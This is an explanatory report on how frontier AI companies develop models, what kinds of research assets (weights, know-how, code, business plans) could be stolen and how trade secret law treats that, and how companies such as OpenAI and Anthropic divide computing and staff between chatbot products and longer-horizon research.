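# General AI research inside companies and the risk of corporate espionage

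## What is frontier AI research, and what counts as stealing it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The few companies that build frontier models sell chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) and also pursue general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The research is very expensive, but much of what it produces would fit on a hard drive or in one person's memory. Rivals and foreign governments therefore have a reason to take the results instead of repeating the work.

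### From raw data to a chatbot

A language model is a network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, which engineers call weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, divides model development into stages, from gathering data to updating a finished product. Frontier companies publish little about what they do at each stage. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a much fuller account. It describes the work behind six models that the Institute of Foundation Models, at a university in Abu Dhabi, released with their data, code and training records. The largest model competes with other freely available models and is not at the frontier, but the order of work is the usual one.

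The team first gathered data from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, then generated much more with software. This synthetic text comes to about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Researchers then run small experiments, because the main training run costs too much to repeat. The K2 Team, for example, planned a batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) of 67 million tokens for its largest model. The team tested the plan on three miniature models, comparing a scaled-down version of the planned batch with one about half as big. They tried nine learning rates each time (the learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the weights). With the smaller batch, the training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, ended between 2.7% and 5.1% lower. On text held back from training, the gain was at most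 1.1%, and one of the three models did very slightly worse. The team halved the batch size for the largest model on this fairly thin evidence.

Richer companies run such experiments on a far larger scale. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models it never released.

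The large run is called pre-training. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights, repeating this cycle throughout the run. The largest K2 model went through 450,000 adjustments at about 34 million tokens each, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. The loss occasionally jumped, and the team resumed from a saved copy of the model. Near step 199,555, it rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Resuming from the copy saved at step 199,500 kept producing the same failure, and the run got past that point only after the engineers went back to step 196,000. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

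Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet fit for practical use. Developers address this with further training, called post-training. The K2 Team made five specialist versions of their largest model, for search, office-type knowledge work, using software tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version attempted tasks in a test environment, a program scored the results, and training reinforced whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model in a few minutes, and finished by training it on worked examples.

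To turn the resulting model into a product, a company adds a chat window, web access, filters against harmful requests and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is the product that OpenAI built around GPT-5 and several other models.

### General AI and the companies that pursue it

OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes that line and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists at the model's launch in September 2026 that the era of AGI had begun. But when they pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another outlet cited by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes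 that the word has become a marketing term. That conclusion is reasonable, because AGI once had a function in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft but no longer triggers anything there, so nobody has to settle whether a given model qualifies.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) names an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals. This would be a system that does the work of the people who now design and test models. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that OpenAI considers a junior version finished and hopes to have the full one by March 2028.

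Longer-horizon research, meaning work on methods and models not tied to the next product release, differs from improving a chatbot mainly in how long it takes to tell whether the work has succeeded. A chatbot team starts with an existing model. It can read users' complaints, adjust the post-training, add a search tool, and see within weeks whether the answers have improved. Longer-horizon researchers may be testing a new training method that fails at every scale they try, or that works at small scale and then fails in a large run. The two kinds of work overlap considerably in practice. The same base model can serve as both a chatbot and a research tool, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra both as a product for businesses and as a step towards its founding goal.

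As of December 2026, the main companies at the frontier are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, through its Meta Superintelligence Labs division; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing capacity of these five developers. By its median estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) have much less computing capacity. In a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

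### Four things a thief could take

The most compact thing to steal is the file of model weights. Anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model without having trained it. The largest K2 model has about 379 billion weights at two bytes each, so its file is about 758 gigabytes and fits on a one-terabyte drive. Anyone may download that file, and several Chinese companies also release their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them. OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their leading models and let customers use those models only through the companies' own services.

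Research know-how is harder to put in a box. It consists of the methods, settings, experimental results and failures that tell a team how to train a better model. The K2 Team found, for instance, that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of a model's size:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}$$

Here $\eta_{\text{best}}$ is the best learning rate and $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token. A model four times as large therefore needs about half the learning rate. The team found this rule by training a series of smaller models, but a visitor could memorise it in a few seconds. Knowing what failed is also useful, because it helps the next team avoid repeating it. Companies that release their models' weights often keep this knowledge private, and *K2-Horizon* notes that the decisions behind open models are rarely published with them.

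The K2 release includes 17 collections of code and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The data is over 28 times the size of the largest model's weights. One small program checks the main training run's recent losses every half hour and, if ten steps in a row are bad enough, restarts the run from an earlier saved copy. A competent engineer could write something similar in a day, though choosing suitable thresholds takes some experience with the particular run. Assembling the training data took far more work than writing a program like this.

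Business plans cover budgets, launch dates, prices, negotiations and hiring. One example is the share of computing that a company gives to research. Denain and Wu say companies rarely disclose such figures, and they could calculate them for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both had to publish accounts when they went public in January 2026.

People say many of these things aloud in meetings, which is partly why a recent arrest drew attention. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee, a Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026) reports that someone had plugged the device into the back of a conference-room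 television and covered it with toilet paper. Prosecutors later alleged that the man had been in contact with a Saudi royal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). His lawyer responded that he "came to the US with a dream", as Combs reports in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). These all remain allegations, and the charge announced at the arrest is for eavesdropping, which is a separate offence from stealing trade secrets.

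### Where learning from a rival becomes stealing

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), it can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, including methods, designs and computer code. Weights, know-how, code and plans can all qualify, depending on how the owner has treated them and who else already knows them. The K2 Team's learning-rate rule cannot be a trade secret now that the team has published it. A trick that every rival already uses cannot be one either, even if the public has never heard of it.

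Industrial espionage is obtaining a company's secrets by unlawful or deceptive means, whether for a rival or for a state. Economic espionage is a narrower term, which in US law means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or its agents. Those agents include any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A company does not qualify merely by being foreign, so an engineer who sells a secret to a private company abroad may be guilty only of ordinary trade secret theft, unless prosecutors can connect the sale to a foreign government.

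The statute's definition of "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic spying, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break it. The definition excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to find out how it works.

That still lets a rival learn a lot, most plainly by reading papers. The K2 Team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens because it was close to the 63 million that DeepSeek had reported for its V3 model, and they copied the basic dimensions of three smaller models from Qwen3, a Chinese family of open models. Nobody would call this stealing. Sometimes a rival learns something from a bare announcement, since researchers who know that a result is possible have a better idea of where to look.

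Testing a rival's product is also normally lawful. Lawyers and courts uniformly accept reverse engineering, even of products that embody trade secrets, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot hard questions and note where it does well.

Distillation also starts with asking a model questions, but it then uses the answers to train another model. The model that answers is called the "teacher" and the one being trained is the "student". Companies routinely use this technique on their own models, and the K2 Team used it to speed theirs up. The dispute is over using a competitor's model as the teacher without permission. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The legal position is awkward because studying a product on open sale looks like reverse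 engineering, but opening accounts under false names to do so looks like misrepresentation.

Hiring is the other difficult case. A company may recruit a rival's researchers, who can't be asked to forget their years of experience, but they can't bring the rival's files with them, and possibly can't use some of the facts they remember. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, says that facts an employee has memorised at work may be trade secrets if they meet the usual definition, and it treats personal skills separately. For example, a researcher who knows how to design a good batch-size experiment can use that skill at any company, but the unpublished batch size that worked in the old employer's last training run may still be that employer's secret.

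## How do companies divide staff, computing and money between chatbots and longer-horizon research?

The frontier companies mostly put research and products under different managers, but both sides use the same base models and draw on the same supply of chips. OpenAI's spending is the best documented. Research and training took about three-quarters of its computing bill in 2024 and about half in 2025, although the amount spent on them nearly doubled. Anthropic's accounts combine the costs of research and of serving customers. Outsiders have to guess even the total number of chips that Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use.

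### Who reports to whom

OpenAI has a research organisation, with Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist, and separate product teams. In May 2026 the company reorganised the product teams around a single app, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Fidji Simo, the executive on the product side, had the title "CEO of AGI Deployment" at the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use coding agents, counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including some who build infrastructure or manage projects.

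In April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London company DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In October 2024 it moved the team behind the Gemini app into the merged laboratory, which put both the chatbot and the long-range research under Hassabis. Search, advertising and the cloud business stayed outside the laboratory.

Meta created Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and chose Alexandr Wang to lead it. He had been head of the data company Scale AI. By August the division had four parts: a small team for the largest models, an older group for fundamental research, and groups for products and infrastructure. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp kept their own staff.

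xAI has been part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. SpaceX has built data centres quickly, but it rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. It therefore earns rent from two of Grok's competitors on chips that it could have used for Grok.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a structure in which a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. New investors who wanted to shift money from research to serving Claude's customers could not outvote the co-founders.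 Anthropic also has a unit that studies AI's effects on society, the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Its staff includes machine learning engineers, so an engineer's job title doesn't show which side of the company they work for.

Safe Superintelligence has no product side. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said its first product would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the company is less of an underdog than it looks because its larger rivals use so much of their computing to serve customers. This only partly makes up for the difference in money. Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion, while Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2025 alone at about $9 billion.

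The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The estimates combine the capacity used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Position | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate company | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
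| Anthropic | Separate company | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because both parent companies have many other uses for their chips, such as renting them to cloud customers and running the recommender systems that choose what people see in a feed. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes each laboratory uses about half of its parent's computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have this problem, but they rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies.

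### OpenAI's 2024 bill as shares

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models to answer requests) and $1 billion for research computing. The research figure was "amortized over multiple years", meaning the cost was spread over several years' accounts, so OpenAI actually spent more than $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure to $2 billion.

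| Use | Reported | Counted for 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 44% |
| Research | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 29% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Together, training and research come to $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 74%. The doubling is a guess, but the share would still be 69% without it, and 77% with a three-year spread.

Microsoft's costs matter more. In 2024 Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and the $1.8 billion for inference presumably leaves that out. Epoch AI thinks this extra inference may have cost less than OpenAI's own. If it had cost the same, research and training would have taken 58% of the combined total.

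The numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Computing costs of roughly $6 billion are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large losses that year.

None of these figures shows what share went to longer-horizon research. Epoch AI grouped training with research because it does not know how OpenAI separates them. The $5 billion includes training GPT-4o, which went straight into ChatGPT, as well as experiments that may never lead to a product. The 74% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share for longer-horizon research than to an estimate of it.

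The final training runs of released models took about a tenth of the $5 billion, or roughly 7% of the whole bill, but that figure is quite uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and the three high ones give about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, since all three guesses would have to be off in the same direction to reach either end.

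### A smaller share of a much larger budget

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other figures suggest a similar split. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. The projected $9 billion for research and training is 54% of that.

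Another way to look at the split is from the customers' side. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, while taking in $6 billion in revenue. It calculated the $4 billion by dividing the year's inference bill in proportion to revenue. OpenAI's revenue for the whole year was about $13 billion, which implies an annual inference bill of about $8.7 billion. This shows that the figures are consistent, but it isn't an independent check because it only recovers the annual estimate Epoch AI started from.

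Researchers did not end up with fewer chips as their share fell, because OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. If the even split still held in December 2025, researchers had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s, more than twice the whole company's capacity a year earlier.

Customers' payments did not cover all this spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. The operating loss of $20.92 billion was more than twice the projected cost of research computing. On those figures, OpenAI would have lost money even without research computing, so investors were paying for the research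 and part of the chatbot.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic reports a single expense for computing and infrastructure. It came to $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. That was about 58% of the quarter's revenue of about $17 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, the expense was $18.808 billion, more than four times the $4.381 billion of the same period in 2025.

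That 58 cents includes other uses besides serving customers, and it doesn't show what share went to research. In the second quarter, revenue was 2.08 times the expense. Anthropic attributed the worse margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Investors can learn something about chip prices from that explanation, but not who used the chips.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is harder still because the two companies account for sales through cloud partners differently. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the computing. The same amount of customer use would therefore have made Anthropic look more like a product company. Epoch AI adds that a developer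 may not control the chips in a partner's data centre. In that case, it could not move them to research even when customer demand was low.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has given the clearest public hint about priorities. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an unofficial summary of an interview, Rao said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of computing for model development "even if it means it's harder to serve customers". The summary infers that Anthropic chose to impose its unpopular usage limits to protect research. That may be right, but a company whose chips can't meet demand would need limits anyway, and Rao did not say how high the minimum is.

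The commercial case for this policy appears in Anthropic's share offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, reads the filing closely and describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, which is also called recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He puts its commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, it needs research on automating research to stay in business, which makes commercial and long-range work harder to separate.

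### Why the line is blurred

When a chatbot and a research tool share a base model, there is no single correct way to divide the model's cost between them. In an invented example, a company spends $400 million on pre-training, $50 million on turning the result into a chatbot and another $50 million on turning it into a coding agent for its own researchers. Research's share of the spending is 10% if the company counts pre-training as a chatbot cost, 90% if it counts it as a research cost, and 50% if it splits it evenly. The same problem affects every real figure for how companies divide money between chatbots and research.

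Products also help research in ways that aren't visible in a company's computing bill. Subscriptions bring in money, and a growing business makes it easier to raise more from investors. Users find failures that the company's tests miss. Where its terms allow, the company can also use their conversations in the next round of post-training.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a cap on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, with exemptions for narrow product development, narrow safety work and use by outside customers. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that belongs under the cap. A company under such a cap would have a reason to relabel research experiments as product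 work.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants companies to publish regular breakdowns of their computing that outside auditors have verified. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) notes that a company could disguise research as customer use by running it through its public service and then using the results internally. It could also pay to have a competitor's model do the work. An auditor would need to know who was using the models and why, as well as how many chips were involved.

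Companies have started to publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes three measures, one of which is how a laboratory allocates its computing. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such numbers.

Companies also move computing quickly between projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Within a week, the number of chips OpenAI assigned to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

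Those percentages are enough to work out how the chips had been divided beforehand. If $A$ is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and $O$ the allocation to all others, then

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \quad\text{so}\quad O \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models' share of the chips in this part of the research therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth in a week. A breakdown for one week could be badly out of date by the next. The change was entirely within research, so it doesn't show how easily OpenAI moves chips between researchers and customers.

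### Research that AI agents do

Researchers are now heavy users of the products their companies sell. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be about $150,000 and $1.75 million. These figures are based on the prices outside customers would pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. This computing is classed as inference, like answering a ChatGPT user, but its purpose is research.

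OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output. That overstates the figure, which measures only how long agents ran and includes time spent on ideas that failed.

The same OpenAI publication reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Research code was the largest category of the agents' output in January. By August it had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning was still a minimal part. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI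 notes that it also had far more computing than in 2025, so the agents alone don't explain the increase.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings of the work by its own models. People supervised the work Claude led.

A weakness of the method is that models from the same family both did the work and rated it, so they might share the same blind spots. The type of work also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides building a model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. An engineering task that Claude leads may save many hours without changing what the company decides to try next.

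A rough calculation helps to put the 26% in proportion. If Claude did that share with no human effort at all, and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

Supervision would lower the result, and Claude's help with the other 74% would raise it. In August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two statements are compatible, and both describe research that is far from fully automated.

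METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could benefit from details of how it uses AI in research.

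### Models that outsiders cannot use yet

Employees usually work with a new model before customers do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released it about five months later, in February 2025. OpenAI's researchers were running experiments on Astra-class models by July 20, 2026, more than six weeks before the company started to release GPT-6 Astra in early September. The wait varies with how much post-training and testing a company does after the main run. OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training over the summer to improve its security.

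The delay between spending on a model and releasing it complicates any comparison of spending with products. When Epoch AI compared the cost of research and training with that of finished models, it matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. If a company's budget doubles every few months, shifting the spending period by a quarter changes the result considerably. The research total also includes the cost of models that are never released.

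A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code, plan experiments and generate training data for its successor. Lifland raises a related problem with proposals to delay only the large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company would accumulate improvements it had not yet used. Lifland warns that China could steal these improvements, or that they could spread to other developers, before the company had trained a model with them.

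## Does the race to ship products crowd out longer-horizon research?

People who say that products crowd out research can mean that research gets a smaller share of the budget, that it gets less money than before, or that researchers have to choose shorter-term projects. At OpenAI, where the evidence is best, research's share has fallen, but spending on it still grew about two and a half times between 2024 and 2025. The complaint about shorter horizons has some support, mostly from current and former staff, though what they describe is closer to a narrowing of the range of research. OpenAI has concentrated on large language models, and researchers with other ideas find it hard to get enough computing power to test them.

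### The code red

On December 1, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3, released two weeks earlier, had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other efforts, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025).

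The Journal's reporters describe the memo as Altman taking sides in an old dispute. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers cared more about technology that could lead to general AI, even if it did little to help someone draft an email. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the two philosophies did not conflict.

Altman's code red mostly moved effort from some products to another, so it is weak evidence that shipping products crowds out longer-horizon research. Of the projects he delayed, advertising is a way to make money from ChatGPT, and Sora was a consumer app. Agents are the closest to longer-horizon research, since an automated researcher would be one, but OpenAI also sells them. The code red may also have been less exceptional than it sounded. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive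 Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one thing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it, according to the Journal. Simo told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). That is easy to believe, because ten days is far too short to develop a frontier model. Altman planned to lift the code red after one more release in January.

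The larger change came in March 2026, when Simo told staff that OpenAI was pausing all "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers, where Anthropic was ahead. Altman and Chen, the head of research, reviewed what to scale back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. A week later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that the app used a lot of computing power when every frontier company was short of it for both research and commercial work.

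*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Sora's staff were due to move to longer-term projects, including robotics and world models, which predict how an environment will change. That plan, at least, favored research over a product. But Bill Peebles, who led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, both left within months. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counts at least 11 senior departures between April and mid-July and lists AI for science among the exploratory projects that OpenAI downgraded or closed. One of the 11, Simo, stepped down for health reasons.

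### Who gets the chips

Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". Through late 2025, those who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas properly, according to people close to the company. Their accounts appear in *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times that draws on ten current and former employees. One former senior employee said researchers outside the main projects felt like "a second-class citizen".

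Giving a project too little computing power can do as much damage as giving it none. Success at small scale can mislead, so a team with a tenth of the chips it needs may learn nothing that would convince a sceptical executive. Sudden changes in allocation also hurt long projects more than short ones. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI often moved computing power between teams at the last minute, according to Calcalist. A team that loses its chips for a week can repeat a one-day test fairly easily, but it may have to abandon an experiment that needs two months.

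Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and people whose requests failed have more reason to talk to a reporter. It is also unclear what counts as "research" in their accounts. The Financial Times found that the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, but both made products. OpenAI placed the Sora team in its research division even though the team's job included launching an app. When such a team loses chips to ChatGPT, OpenAI is moving resources from one product to another.

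Chen rejected the newspaper's account. He said long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that staff had proposed themselves. The claim of a majority is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's computing in 2025. Research used roughly half of it, and that half included training the models behind ChatGPT, so the claim holds only if nearly all of that training counts as foundational research.

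### Researchers who left

Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI, announced in January 2026, is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over priorities. He joined in 2019, when the company had about 30 employees, and worked on the reasoning research that became o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to The Decoder, he left to pursue risky fundamental research that was no longer possible at OpenAI, and he complained that all the major AI companies were building nearly identical technology and pushing researchers towards short-term wins.

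Tworek was particularly interested in continual learning, which would let a model learn from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others who knew about the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

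So the argument was partly about science. A chief scientist with a limited number of chips has to turn down some projects even if the company sells nothing. Competition probably made the refusal more likely, since every chip used on an unpopular idea was one fewer for catching up with Google. But the two men disagreed much more about method than about timing. Tworek thinks general AI could arrive by 2029, while OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028.

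The Financial Times links two other departures to the same change in strategy, but these departures reveal little about longer-horizon research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, complained about his team's independence, writing in a farewell message that it was under pressure to act as an "informal promotional entity" for OpenAI, according to TechBriefly (2026). Andrea Vallone led research on how models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not comment, and she joined Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot.

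Researchers have continued to leave. The theoretical physicist Xi Yin announced his departure in November 2026, about five months after news of his hiring, according to *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said he wanted to explore new directions, but that is too vague to explain why he left.

### Money and users

The main argument for combining products with research is that the products pay for the research. OpenAI's audited accounts put research and development at $7.81 billion of $12.48 billion in total costs in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) gives $19.18 billion of $34 billion for 2025. Research and development fell from 63% to 56% of costs, but spending on it grew nearly 2.5 times. Like the computing figures,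 these totals don't separate out longer-horizon work, but research as a whole is very unlikely to have shrunk.

Most of the share of costs that research lost went to sales and marketing, which rose from 9% to 17%. The cost of revenue, which covers serving customers, rose only from 21% to 22%. But Epoch AI's figures imply that inference cost about $8.7 billion, more than the entire cost of revenue in the accounts, so OpenAI may book some of the computing for its non-paying users as marketing.

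A falling share is also to be expected when a research company starts to find customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 1.5 times as much on research computing as on computing for customers, according to Epoch AI. For MiniMax and Z.ai, which published figures for only part of the year, the ratios were about 3.7 and 20. Z.ai looks by far the most devoted to research on this measure, largely because it had so few customers. Anthropic's research computing cost over 20 times as much as Z.ai's, although Anthropic's figure is an estimate and covers a full year, while Z.ai's covers six months.

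Anthropic is a better example than OpenAI for people who think products can finance research, because investors are covering OpenAI's losses. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of that money. It can pay for a great deal of research without raising more.

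Chen also argues that releasing models to users speeds up research by providing feedback. ChatGPT's history gives this argument mixed support. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, its main chatbot model from May 2024, partly on what users preferred. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers used their choices to adjust the model. Voters on LM Arena loved early versions with a lot of this training, but people who worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that these versions hardly improved on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning.

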